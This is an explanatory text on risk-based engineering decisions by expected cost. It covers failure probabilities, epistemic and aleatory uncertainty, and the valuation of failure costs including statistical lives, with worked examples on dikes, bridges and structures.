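# Risk-based decisions by expected cost: building the utility from failure probability, failure cost and action cost, and when not to use money

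## The formula and what it assumes

Risk-based decision-making is a method for choosing between options when something may go badly wrong and preventing it costs money. Engineers and public bodies use it to decide how high to build a dike or when to close a damaged bridge. For each option, they multiply the probability of failure by the cost of failure and add the price of the option. They then pick the option with the smallest total. The method is an application of expected utility theory, the standard account in economics and philosophy of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

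Suppose the owner of a structure can spend €30,000 on a measure that cuts the probability of failure, over the period the decision covers, from 0.01 to 0.002. Failure would cost €5 million. The owner's possible bills look like this:

| | If the structure fails | If it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | €5,000,000 (probability 0.01) | €0 (probability 0.99) | €50,000 |
| Take the measure | €5,030,000 (probability 0.002) | €30,000 (probability 0.998) | €40,000 |

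On average the measure saves €10,000, so the owner should take it.

Each row of the table is an option, also called an act or action: something the decision-maker can do. Each of the four bills under "fails" and "does not" is an outcome. Utility is a number attached to an outcome, higher for outcomes the decision-maker prefers, and here it is simply the bill with a minus sign in front. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*,

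EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o and P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o given act A. That dependence on the act matters for safety decisions, because most protective measures work by changing the probabilities and leave the outcomes much as they were.

TU Delft's *Decision Analysis*, a textbook chapter for civil engineers, also describes an alternative to averaging called minimax, which ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax gives an odd answer here, because an owner who followed it would refuse the measure even if it left only a tiny chance of failure. The worst outcome with the measure would still be failure, at a total cost of €5.03 million, compared with €5 million for doing nothing.

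### Deriving the formula

Write p_F for the failure probability under a given option, c_F for the failure cost, and c_a for the action cost, which the decision-maker pays whether or not failure occurs. There are two outcomes. If failure occurs, utility is −c_F − c_a. If it does not, utility is −c_a. Weighting each by its probability gives

u = p_F · (−c_F − c_a) + (1 − p_F) · (−c_a).

The action cost appears in both terms with weights that add up to one, so it comes out whole:

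u = −p_F · c_F − c_a.

*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula as a typical utility function for risk-based decisions, along with a version that does not use money.

Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026), in *The Last Expectation*, derive an equivalent formula from costs. They take the cost in any state of the world to be c_a, plus c_F if the structure fails in that state, and average over all the states. The average of a quantity that is 1 if the structure fails and 0 otherwise is the probability of failure, so the expected cost is c_a + p_F · c_F. This is the utility above with its sign reversed, so the option with the highest expected utility is always the one with the lowest expected cost.

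The meaning of "loss" varies between fields. The product p_F · c_F is the expected loss, which engineers often call "risk", and it excludes the action cost. Statisticians often use "loss" to mean the negative of the whole utility. Straub and colleagues avoid that usage because most people take "loss" to mean physical or economic damage.

The failure probability p_F involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness that the decision-maker cannot reduce before choosing, as in the highest water level a levee will meet in the next fifty years. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data or a better model could reduce, as in the levee's current strength, which has a definite value that nobody has measured exactly. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, base the distinction on whether the modeller sees a possibility of reducing the uncertainty,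 so the same quantity can be reclassified when a new kind of measurement becomes available. The formula's p_F is an average over the aleatory uncertainty, and may itself be uncertain for epistemic reasons.

### When a measure is worth its cost

Most practical choices compare an option with some cheaper alternative, often doing nothing. Let the cheaper option have failure probability p_0 and action cost c_0, and the dearer one p_1 and c_1. The dearer option has the higher utility when

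−p_1 · c_F − c_1 > −p_0 · c_F − c_0,

and moving the terms around gives the threshold rule:

(p_0 − p_1) · c_F > c_1 − c_0.

The rule is to act if the drop in failure probability times the failure cost exceeds the extra action cost. For the €30,000 measure, that product is 0.008 × €5 million = €40,000, which is more than €30,000.

For a given failure cost, a measure's value depends on the absolute drop in failure probability. A measure that reduced the probability from 0.1 to 0.092 would be worth the same €40,000, although it prevents only 8% of failures while the original measure prevents 80%. A measure that prevents 80% of failures in a structure with a failure probability of 0.001 would be worth only €4,000. To value a measure that "cuts the risk by 80%", one therefore also needs to know the initial risk.

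Dividing both sides of the rule by the drop in probability gives a form that is often more useful:

c_F > (c_1 − c_0) / (p_0 − p_1).

The right-hand side is the break-even failure cost, here €30,000 / 0.008 = €3.75 million. An owner who is unsure whether failure would cost €4 million or €8 million doesn't need a better estimate, because the measure is worth its cost in either case. If the estimates range from €2 million to €6 million, the owner can't decide from the range alone, because it includes the break-even cost. The formula can also be rearranged to find the break-even reduction in failure probability. If failure costs €5 million, a €30,000 measure has to lower the failure probability by more than 0.006 to pay for itself.

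TU Delft's chapter has an example with much more room for error. A contractor is digging a construction pit beside a river, and groundwater pressure may burst the clay layer at the bottom. The flood would do an estimated €5 million of damage. A drainage system costs €150,000 and lowers the failure probability from 0.12 to 0.04. The expected cost is €600,000 without drainage and €350,000 with it (€200,000 of expected loss plus €150,000 for the system). The break-even failure cost is €150,000 / 0.08, or about €1.9 million, so drainage would still be the right choice if the damage estimate were twice the true figure. For the €30,000 measure, an overestimate by a third is enough to reach break-even.

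### The cost-loss model

The simplest form of the rule comes from weather forecasting, where it goes by the name of the cost-loss model. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to a 1922 paper on weather warnings by the meteorologist Anders Ångström. A user can pay a cost C for protection before a possible bad event such as ice on the road. Protection is complete: the user who has paid C loses nothing more, whatever the weather does. The user who has not paid loses L if the event occurs and nothing if it does not. With p for the probability of the event, protection costs C for certain and going without costs p · L on average, so the user should act when

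p > C / L.

This is the threshold rule with p_1 set to zero. The ratio C/L varies considerably between users, and Richardson collects estimates from earlier studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. An orchard owner should therefore act on some forecasts that a road authority can reasonably ignore. A forecaster who issues only a yes or a no has already chosen a threshold for the users, and it will be wrong for many of them.

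Protection is seldom complete, so Richardson extends the model to partial protection. The threshold becomes the cost of acting divided by the part of the loss that acting can prevent. For example, the €30,000 measure might protect against an event with probability 0.01, such as an extreme flood, that always destroys the unprotected structure and destroys the protected one in one case out of five. If the measure gave complete protection, it would be worth buying whenever the event's probability was above €30,000 / €5 million = 0.006. Because it prevents only four-fifths of the €5 million loss on average, the threshold rises to €30,000 / €4 million = 0.0075. The event's probability of 0.01 is still above that, so the measure is worth buying, as in the earlier result.

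### Why only ratios matter

Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every utility, doesn't change the choice. Suppose the new utility of each outcome is x · U + y, with x greater than zero. Because each option's probabilities add up to one, its new expected utility is x · EU + y. The ranking of the options therefore stays the same.

Adding a constant covers costs that are the same whatever happens. If the owner has already spent €1 million on the structure, both averages in the table go up by €1 million, and the average cost with the measure is still €10,000 lower. The constant must be the same for every option, since a sum added to only one option raises that option's action cost.

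Multiplying covers changes of unit, such as euros into dollars, but one can go further and divide everything by the failure cost. The formula becomes

u = −p_F − c_a / c_F,

and the two options score −0.01 for doing nothing and −0.002 − 0.006 = −0.008 for the measure. The euros have gone. All that remains of the two costs is their ratio, 0.006. Forecasters rely on this routinely: the evaluation in *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on six-hour forecasts of extreme rain, sets L to 1 and varies only C/L.

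The formula requires a number for how bad paying for the option is compared with how bad failure is, but that number need not come from prices. Richardson suggests asking the user to choose between hypothetical gambles. One would ask the owner how likely failure would have to be before complete protection was worth paying for. An answer of "about six in a thousand" would give the ratio of 0.006 without putting a price on the protection or the failure. If all options cost the same, the action cost is a constant and the option with the lowest failure probability is best.

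This freedom has a limit, because utilities must do more than put the outcomes in the right order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a walker who thinks rain has a probability of 0.6 is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose walking dry without the umbrella has a utility of 10, walking dry with it has 5, and getting wet has 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. The second set of numbers describes someone who minds getting wet less, relative to carrying an umbrella. An analyst who scores the consequences of a dike breach from one to five, making sure only that worse consequences get worse scores, can reverse a recommendation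 in the same way without noticing.

### The assumptions

Like most textbook decision theory, the formula assumes a single decision-maker who knows all the options and the possible outcomes of each. In practice, this assumption often doesn't hold, according to TU Delft's chapter. Four further assumptions are more specific to the formula.

*There is one failure event.* The derivation assumes that a structure either fails or does not, but many losses vary in severity. In an illustrative example from Straub and colleagues, damage is zero as long as the load on a protection system stays below its capacity, then grows with the excess load. The expected loss is then an average over possible severities. It can still be written as p_F · c_F if c_F is the average damage given failure, but that average may well differ between a weak system and a strong one.

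*The failure cost is fixed.* The threshold rule uses the same c_F for every option. Some of the best safety measures break this assumption because they make a failure less harmful without making it less likely. Li, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, model a manager who can issue a warning and close a bridge to traffic. If the open bridge collapses, the cost includes reconstruction, deaths, running costs and lost time. If the closed bridge collapses, the cost no longer includes deaths. Suppose that €4 million of the €5 million in the owner's case stood for deaths, and that for €30,000 the owner could install an alarm that always emptied the building in time. The failure probability would stay at 0.01, so the threshold rule with a fixed failure cost would value the alarm at zero. Yet the alarm would lower the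 expected loss from €50,000 to €10,000, as much as the original measure does. Giving each option its own failure cost and comparing the products of probability and cost solves this problem, but there is then no single break-even failure cost to report.

*Losses count in proportion to their size.* Under the formula, a 1% chance of losing €5 million is as bad as a certain bill of €50,000. A decision-maker who agrees is called risk-neutral. Friedli and colleagues explicitly assume risk neutrality for simplicity, but it is hard to defend for an owner whom a €5 million loss would bankrupt. Richardson thinks most forecast users are probably risk-averse, which means they would pay for protection at probabilities below C/L. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, argues that reducing large accumulated losses generally matters more to people than reducing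 small ones, and that expected loss alone is then too narrow a measure.

*Both costs are in the same unit.* The formula adds p_F · c_F to c_a, and one cannot add deaths to euros. Rescaling does not help, because it multiplies both terms by the same number and they stay in different units. The break-even form makes the problem easier, because the owner only has to judge whether avoiding failure is worth more than €3.75 million, rather than put an exact price on it. A builder's estimate can settle that for a flooded basement, but if failure means deaths, the owner still has to compare lives with money.

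## Calculating the probability of failure

A particular dike or bridge has usually never failed, so counting past failures can't give its failure probability. Engineers calculate it from a model of what the structure can bear and what it may have to bear:

1. Define the failure event and the period. "The dike breaches at least once in the next fifty years" is precise enough, and "the dike is unsafe" is not. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, calls practically any statement about reliability meaningless without a period.
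2. Write the limit condition. With R for the resistance (the largest load the structure can carry) and S for the load, failure means R − S < 0. If the period is fifty years, S is the highest load in those fifty years.
3. Sort the inputs into aleatory ones, X_a, and epistemic ones, X_e. The load often supplies both. In an example from Straub and colleagues, the load itself is aleatory, but the parameter that sets how high loads typically run is epistemic.
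4. Hold the epistemic inputs fixed and average over the aleatory ones. The result, p_F(X_e, a), is the failure probability under action a if the epistemic inputs had those values.
5. To choose an action, average p_F(X_e, a) over the epistemic inputs, weighting each value by how probable it seems, and put the result into the formula.

Some simple models have an exact solution for step 4. For others, engineers often use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the aleatory inputs at random many times and counts how often R − S is negative. This is slow for rare failures, because with a p_F of 0.00001, a million draws produce about ten failures. Vrouwenvelder describes a faster approximation, the first-order reliability method. It searches for the most likely combination of inputs that causes failure and treats the boundary between failure and survival as straight near that point. The search may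 find the wrong point, or the boundary may curve too much, and Vrouwenvelder warns that either problem can go unnoticed.

### A worked example

*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an exact solution. The resistance R has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the load S has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. Both are normal and independent, so R − S is also normal, with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of √(10² + 4²) = 10.77. Failure occurs when R − S falls below zero, which is 30 / 10.77 = 2.79 standard deviations below its mean. Engineers call this number the reliability index, and it corresponds to a failure probability of p_F = 0.00267.

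This calculation treats the mean resistance as known. Suppose instead that the owner has only a rough idea of it, and that a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 5 describes that idea. Step 4 now gives a different p_F for each possible mean. With a failure cost of €10 million, three of the possibilities look like this:

| Mean resistance | p_F | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.0101 | €101,000 |
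| 50 | 0.0027 | €27,000 |
| 55 | 0.0006 | €6,000 |

If the mean is 5 lower than the owner's best guess, p_F rises by 0.0075, but if it is 5 higher, p_F falls by only 0.0021. These changes don't cancel, so the average p_F is higher than the p_F at the best guess. Step 5 also has an exact solution here because the extra uncertainty adds to the variance. The standard deviation becomes √(10² + 4² + 5²) = 11.87, the reliability index drops to 2.53, and the average p_F is about 0.0058.

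Now suppose that a €40,000 measure would remove the risk entirely. If p_F is 0.00267, the expected loss is about €27,000, and the owner should turn the measure down. If p_F is 0.0058, the expected loss is about €58,000, and the owner should buy it. The structure and the prices are the same in both calculations. The second differs only in that it includes the owner's uncertainty about the mean resistance.

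### Why keep the two layers apart?

For this one choice, the owner needs only the average p_F, because the expected utility of doing nothing is −p_F · c_F and its average over the epistemic inputs depends only on the average of p_F. Another owner might know that the mean resistance is exactly 50 but have more variable material, with a standard deviation of 11.18. That owner also gets a p_F of 0.0058 and should also buy.

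The measure breaks even at a p_F of 0.004, which corresponds to a mean resistance of about 48.6. For the owner who is unsure of the mean, there is a 61% chance that it is higher than this, which would make the measure poor value. Buying the measure is still the right decision on present knowledge, but a load test might reveal a higher mean in time to save the €40,000. The owner with the erratic material already knows the mean, so a better estimate of it is worth nothing. To calculate the information value of a test (the expected gain in utility from learning something before choosing), an analyst therefore needs p_F as a function of the epistemic inputs, not just its average.

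In an example by Li and colleagues, epistemic uncertainty makes the possible values of p_F span several orders of magnitude. When all four parameters are uncertain, each with a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, the average p_F rises to 0.022, and the middle 95% of possible values runs from about 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.16.

They then update the calculation with five measurements of the resistance, averaging 43.6, and five of the load, averaging 31. Both averages are worse than assumed. Li and colleagues describe the new ranges for p_F as narrower, and the ratio between the top and bottom of the 95% range does fall, from about seven million to 63. But the range now runs from 0.004 to 0.24, with a higher top than before, so more data can make a structure look more dangerous even while reducing the uncertainty about it.

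Keeping the layers of uncertainty separate takes work. SSHAC, an expert committee on earthquake hazard studies, insisted on separating them throughout. According to *Treatment of Uncertainty*, the National Academies' review of the committee's method, much if not most of the effort in such a study would go into handling uncertainty.

An input's layer is also not always obvious, because the split between layers, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen define it, is a modelling choice. One check is to reclassify the doubtful inputs and see whether the insights that matter for the decision change, as the US laboratory PNNL does in a safety study.

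The split is a choice, but it can still affect the result. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen point out that epistemic uncertainty can make events dependent. Suppose two dikes share a design whose mean resistance is either 45 or 55, with equal probability, and are otherwise unrelated. Each has a p_F of about 0.0054. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 0.000029 chance that both fail. The correct figure is 0.000052, nearly twice as high, because a weak design weakens both dikes. This makes no difference to the owner of one dike, but it might matter to a water authority that can repair only one breach at a time.

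### When averaging the aleatory part first is safe

Step 4 averages over the aleatory inputs before utility comes into the calculation. Straub and colleagues give the condition for doing this. Let Y be the quantity that the model predicts and u′(Y, a) the utility written as a function of it. The shortcut is valid if

E[u′(Y, a)] = E_e[u′(E_a[Y], a)],

where E_a averages over the aleatory inputs with the epistemic ones fixed, and E_e then averages over the epistemic ones. It is enough that utility is linear in Y, so that a graph of utility against Y is a straight line.

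The basic formula meets this condition because utility, −c_F · Y − c_a, is linear in Y, where Y is 1 for failure and 0 for survival.

Averaging losses before calculating utility can give the wrong expected utility when losses vary in severity and utility is not linear in money. Suppose a flood causes either no damage or €10 million of damage, with equal probability, and the owner's utility is minus the square of the damage in millions of euros. The expected utility is the average of 0 and −100, which is −50. An analyst who averages the damage first gets €5 million and a utility of −25, which understates the expected loss of utility by half. To avoid this error, Straub and colleagues average the utility itself.

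If the failure cost is also uncertain, the analyst has to average the product p_F · c_F in step 5. Multiplying the separate averages gives the same answer only if the probability and the cost are uncorrelated. A dike crest that is lower than the drawings show, for example, may make a breach both more likely and more damaging.

### Intervals instead of probabilities

Step 5 requires a probability distribution for quantities such as the mean resistance. Some researchers object that an analyst who merely lacks information about a quantity has no probability distribution for it. *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* argues that the prominence of probability theory has blurred the distinction between physical variability and lack of information.

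The objection has some force, because the recommendation can depend on a probability distribution that the owner doesn't know. Suppose the owner in the worked example knows only that the mean resistance lies between 45 and 55. Treating every value in that range as equally likely gives an averaged p_F of 0.0035 and an expected loss of €35,000, so the owner should refuse the €40,000 measure. Putting half the probability on each end of the range raises these to 0.0054 and €54,000, so the owner should buy it. The range doesn't exclude the second distribution, though few people would choose it.

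The alternative is to carry the range through the calculation. A probability box, or p-box, puts upper and lower bounds on the distribution of each input, which gives an interval for p_F. Li and colleagues let the mean resistance vary from 45 to 55, its standard deviation from 9 to 11, the mean load from 18 to 22 and its standard deviation from 3 to 5. The resulting p_F lies between 0.00005 and 0.028, a range they consider too wide to be meaningful. They get a similar result for a more realistic case, a foundation strip on soil with a safety factor of 2. Its p_F is 0.039 if they take the soil parameters as known, and between 0.003 and 0.22 if they let four of them vary by 5% to 19% in either direction.

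Fuzzy sets refine this by grading the values within a range. In Li and colleagues' version, the best estimate of each parameter has a membership of 1, and membership falls in a straight line to 0 at the ends of the range. For each level of membership, the analyst takes the parameter values at or above that level and calculates the interval for p_F. These intervals are nested and shrink to the single value 0.00267 at a membership of 1. More data on the parameters would be useful if the intervals shrink quickly as membership rises, but would not help much if the upper end hardly moves and the owner cares only about the worst case.

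Neither method produces a single p_F to multiply by the failure cost, so the owner needs a further decision rule. One rule is to use the upper end of the interval. Li and colleagues accept this for checking the safety of existing structures but think it can be overly conservative for designing new ones. In *On the Robustness of Structural Risk Optimization with Respect to Epistemic Uncertainties*, Beck, Gomes and Bazan (2012) instead use fuzzy sets to describe errors in the inputs and look for designs whose total cost is less sensitive to them. These designs are generally more conservative than designs that minimise expected cost, and a more pessimistic expert gets a more conservative design. These methods keep judgement out of the probabilities, but choosing the decision rule or the ranges still requires it.

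Straub and colleagues see no reason not to represent epistemic uncertainty with probabilities, whether as degrees of belief or as a pragmatic choice. Vrouwenvelder adds that treating both kinds of uncertainty alike lets the analyst combine them in one decision and update them as data come in. Li and colleagues, who recommend intervals and fuzzy sets for some purposes, concede that neither has a built-in way to be updated with new data. For a choice by expected cost, the case for probabilities seems stronger, because the owner has to choose anyway and a distribution at least makes the assumption explicit, so others can dispute it.

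Intervals are still a good check on the result. If the whole interval for p_F had been above the break-even value of 0.004, the owner could have bought the measure without choosing a distribution.

### Do calculated probabilities match observed failures?

Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025) describe several interpretations of a calculated failure probability in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*. Frequentists interpret it as the share of similar structures that will fail in the period, while Bayesians interpret it as a degree of belief based on the available information. Engineers also call it "nominal" to stress that it holds only for a particular model and set of observations. They also ask how closely such calculations can be expected to match actual failures.

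The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) publishes standard distributions for loads and material strengths. Its *Annex D* adopts the Bayesian interpretation of probability for structural design, because the data are almost always too scarce for the frequentist one. The annex claims only that careful calculations will be correct on average over many decisions, provided that the judgement in them is neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall.

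JCSS also leaves gross errors out of its numbers, such as a serious mistake in the design or on the building site, and names them as a main reason why calculated probabilities and failure frequencies differ. One would therefore expect more failures than the calculations predict. Proske, in *Versagenshäufigkeit und Versagenswahrscheinlichkeit von Brücken*, quotes a textbook by Spaethe that draws this conclusion. The data that Proske (2023), in *Development of Safety in Structural Standards*, collected mostly point the other way. The figures below are medians, per 100,000 structures per year:

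| Structure | Calculated failures | Observed collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 20 | 12 |
| Dams | 35 | 30 |
| Tunnels | 53 | 22 |
| Retaining walls | 135 | 81 |
| Buildings (without earthquakes and floods) | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Wind turbines | 12 | 9 |
| Nuclear power plants | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Proske concludes that structures are on average safer than calculated, and credits quality assurance and conservative assumptions. The comparison is rough, though. Proske and Schmid (2022), in *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings*, explain that "failure" in a calculation usually means that the load exceeds the resistance at one point of one structural element, which may not bring the building down. Their calculated values for buildings come from 21 publications, which they don't consider representative, and range from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻¹ per year. When they include earthquakes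 and floods, the ratio of calculated to observed values could be anywhere from just below 1 to well over 20. The medians may be close partly because unmodelled reserves of strength offset unmodelled human error, and their closeness is weak evidence that any single calculation is right.

In a decision by expected cost, the failure probability and the failure cost have to refer to the same event. If c_F is the cost of a collapse and p_F is the probability of overloading one beam, their product overstates the expected loss.

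Leaving out gross errors is often less serious, because the ranking of the options stays the same if these errors add the same amount to the failure probability under every option and the failure cost is fixed. The omission matters when an option works by catching errors. For example, a calculation without gross errors would show no benefit from an independent check of the drawings.

### Common errors

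In the worked example, using the best estimate (the most likely value) of each uncertain parameter gives a failure probability p_F of 0.00267, while averaging over the possible values gives 0.0058. *Including Epistemic Uncertainty in Engineering Decision Making*, a 2023 conference paper, finds that this problem is worst when data are scarce or failure is very improbable. In the example, failure is less probable if the mean load is 5 instead of 20. The best-estimate p_F is then 0.000015 and the averaged one is 0.000075, so the error grows from a factor of about two to a factor of five.

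The probability of failure also depends on the shape of the distributions. Replacing the normal distributions with lognormal ones that have the same means and standard deviations lowers p_F from 0.00267 to about 0.0005. JCSS notes that determining the right shape would take an unrealistic amount of data, so it standardises the shapes. The shapes in its code are therefore largely best estimates.

Yearly and lifetime failure probabilities are easy to confuse because engineers use both. According to Vrouwenvelder, the European standard EN 1990 sets its usual reliability target for a working life of fifty years, while limits on the risk to human life are usually per year. Suppose a structure has a failure probability of 0.0002 per year, a failure cost of €10 million and fifty years of service ahead, and a one-off measure costing €40,000 would remove the risk. An analyst who compares that cost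 with the yearly expected loss of €2,000 will reject the measure. But over fifty years the failure probability is 1 − (1 − 0.0002)⁵⁰, or about 0.01, so the expected loss is about €100,000 before discounting future losses.

The conversion from yearly to lifetime probability assumes that the years are independent, which does not hold under epistemic uncertainty. For example, a dike may be equally likely to be weak, with a yearly failure probability of 0.02, or strong, with 0.0002. Converting the average of 0.0101 per year gives a fifty-year probability of 40%, which is too high because a weak dike is weak every year. The correct calculation converts each case first, which gives 64% and 1%, and then averages them to get 32%.

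*Leaving out failure modes.* A dike may fail because water flows over it or seeps underneath. If the probabilities over the period are 0.002 and 0.003, the probability of at least one of these failures is between 0.003 and 0.005, depending on how often they occur together. When the modes have different consequences, Beck and colleagues multiply each mode's probability by its own failure cost and add the results.

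Omitting a major failure mode can make the rest of the calculation almost irrelevant. Proske reports that river processes, such as water scouring away the ground around foundations, are the main cause of bridge collapses. The floods of July 2021 brought down at least 62 bridges in Germany. An analysis of traffic loads alone, however careful, would not have included that risk.

Vrouwenvelder thinks that completely unknown hazards are very rare, and that forgotten, neglected or underestimated ones matter more. Engineers guard against these by designing for robustness, so that local damage, whatever its cause, does not spread and bring down the whole structure. Vrouwenvelder suggests that even a rough estimate of how likely the initial damage is may let them weigh the cost of robustness against its benefit, as they would for any other measure.

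## Putting a price on failure and on action

The cost of damage to the structure itself is fairly easy to estimate. Lentz (2007), in *Acceptability of Civil Engineering Decisions Involving Human Consequences*, puts it at roughly the original construction cost. Lost business is harder to estimate, and deaths and injuries are harder still. Lentz estimates deaths from the number of people present, the chance that they escape and the chance that those who don't escape die. If a building holds 200 people on average, 90% get out in time and 30% of the rest die, a collapse would kill six people on average.

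### What each cost includes

For a dike, the components of the failure cost and the action cost might look like this:

| Cost | Component | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Repair | Closing the breach, draining the land, rebuilding houses |
| Failure | Lost service | Roads and farmland out of use |
| Failure | Knock-on losses | Moving people and cattle, lost production |
| Failure | Deaths and injuries | Drowning, disease after the flood |
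| Failure | Environmental harm | Fuel and chemicals leaking from flooded tanks |
| Action | Building | Land, clay, labour |
| Action | Upkeep | Inspections, raising the dike again as it sinks |
| Action | Disruption | Closed roads, houses demolished to make room |
| Action | New risks | Accidents on the building site |

Estimates of knock-on losses are often little more than guesses. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, van Dantzig (1956) calculated the best height for Dutch dikes and allowed for knock-on losses by multiplying the value of the goods behind the dike by 1.2.

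The costs also depend on who is deciding. Rackwitz (2003), in *Risk Control and Optimization for Structural Facilities*, points out that they may differ between the owner, the builder, the users and society. Lentz notes that a private owner interested only in profit will ignore deaths and damage to neighbours' property unless legally liable for them. A public body should count these losses whether or not it is liable.

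### Double counting

It is easy to count the same loss twice when a list of components is long. Suppose a bridge costs €3 million to build, would bring its users benefits worth €8 million over its life, and would cost €0.5 million to clear away after a collapse. In Rackwitz's model, the failure cost depends on what happens next. If nobody replaces the bridge, the users lose the benefit and the owner pays for clearance, which makes €8.5 million. If the owner rebuilds, the users keep the benefit, and the failure cost is €3.5 million. An analyst who adds up all three items gets €11.5 million, which is wrong in both cases. (Rackwitz assumes that rebuilding takes no time. If it takes two years, two years of lost benefit belong in the failure cost as well.)

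Compensation is another source of double counting. If the owner pays €1 million to the victims' families, the owner loses what the families gain. A public body that counts everyone's gains and losses should leave the payment out, because it cancels out and the deaths are already counted. The owner should include the payment in its own accounts.

A good check on the failure cost is to compare the world with the failure to the world without it, under the same action. The cost is the value of the difference. If a shop is destroyed, the loss is either its market value or its future profits, not both, because the market value already reflects the profits buyers expect.

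### Pricing deaths

An agency that wants to count deaths and repair bills in the same total needs a monetary value for a death, though many people object on ethical grounds to putting a price on a life. Most agencies base this value on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, rather than trying to work out what a particular person's life is worth.

Suppose a safety measure lowers the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, and each would pay $142 for it. The measure prevents one death on average, and the group would pay $14.2 million in total. This sum is the value of a statistical life. "Statistical" means that nobody knows whose death the measure will prevent. The figure applies to small risks, and someone who would pay $142 to avoid a risk of 1 in 100,000 would not necessarily agree to die for $14.2 million.

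The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021). The method has stayed the same since 2013, and the increase reflects rises in prices and real incomes.

Multiplying the figure by the number of deaths an option prevents on average gives the value of preventing them. If a breach would kill ten people and an option lowers its probability by 0.008, the option prevents 0.08 deaths on average, which is worth about $1.1 million before counting any property damage it prevents.

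Lentz reports that people are willing to pay much more for greater safety than they stand to gain from it in lifetime earnings. A failure cost based only on lost earnings is therefore likely to be too low. But adding lost earnings to the value of a statistical life would count them twice, because the amount people will pay to stay alive already reflects what they would earn and spend.

Government departments estimate these values in different ways. *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* (2026) proposes a framework that would make them consistent. Inconsistent values can lead to avoidable deaths. For example, if a road agency turns down measures that would save a life for €6 million while a flood agency pays €10 million per life saved, moving some of the flood agency's money to roads would save more people for the same total spending.

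### The life quality index

The life quality index compares income with life expectancy instead of pricing deaths directly. Safety measures usually cost money, which lowers average disposable income, but they raise average life expectancy by preventing deaths. Lentz calls a measure acceptable if the index rises or stays the same, and credits Lind with bringing this type of criterion into engineering in 1994.

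Rackwitz derives a version of the index from the utility of consumption. Leaving out discounting, a person's remaining lifetime utility is

L = u(c) · e,

where c is yearly consumption, e is remaining life expectancy and u(c) = (c^q − 1)/q. The parameter q lies between 0 and 1, and a lower q means that extra consumption adds less to the utility of people who already have a lot. If c is large, the −1 makes only a modest difference. Without it, a small loss of income Δc exactly offsets a small gain in life expectancy Δe when

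q · Δc/c = Δe/e.

In a population with an average consumption of €25,000 a year and 40 years of remaining life expectancy, a measure that adds 0.0004 years (about three and a half hours) to life expectancy raises it by 0.001%. With q = 0.2, the measure would be acceptable if it lowered consumption by up to 0.005%, or €1.25 per person per year.

The index therefore contains an implicit price for life. Over 40 years, each person pays €50 for 0.0004 years of life, which is €125,000 per year of life. A death that shortens a life by 40 years would count as a loss of €5 million.

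This price equals c/q, so it depends heavily on q. If q were 0.1, the same death would count as €10 million. Restoring the −1 in u(c) would lower the price by about 13% in the example with q = 0.2. Adding a constant to the utility of every outcome normally leaves a choice unchanged, but the index multiplies u(c) by years of life, so a constant in u(c) changes the utility of a long life more than that of a short one.

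Rackwitz expects that measuring the quality of life by income will cause "some moral indignation at first sight". The defence is that a country's income also pays for medical care, safer roads and safer buildings, so money spent on an inefficient safety measure could have saved more life elsewhere.

### When probability and cost move together

If the failure probability and the failure cost are correlated, multiplying their separate averages can cause a large error. Suppose a dike is in one of two equally likely states:

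| State | p_F | c_F | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.001 | €1 million | €1,000 |
| Bad | 0.009 | €9 million | €81,000 |
| Average | 0.005 | €5 million | €41,000 |

The product of the averages is 0.005 × €5 million = €25,000, but the true expected loss is €41,000. The difference of €16,000 is the covariance of p_F and c_F, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. An owner who used the product of the averages would turn down a €30,000 measure that removed the risk, although it would reduce the expected loss by €41,000.

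The error can also be an overestimate. If the higher probability went with the lower cost, the expected loss would be €9,000 in both states, so €25,000 would be far too high.

The water level that breaches a dike can also affect how much damage the flood does. *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2006), a study for the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, considers places where a higher level at the moment of the breach means more damage. If the probability of exceeding a level falls exponentially at a rate α per metre, and the damage grows exponentially at a rate ν per metre, the average damage given a breach is α/(α − ν) times the damage when the water only just reaches the top of the dike. With α = 2.6 and ν = 0.6, this factor is 1.3, so an analyst who prices only the smallest flood that overtops the dike leaves out almost a quarter of the expected loss. The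 formula works only if ν is smaller than α, because otherwise the average damage is infinite. In practice, the damage can't exceed the value of everything behind the dike.

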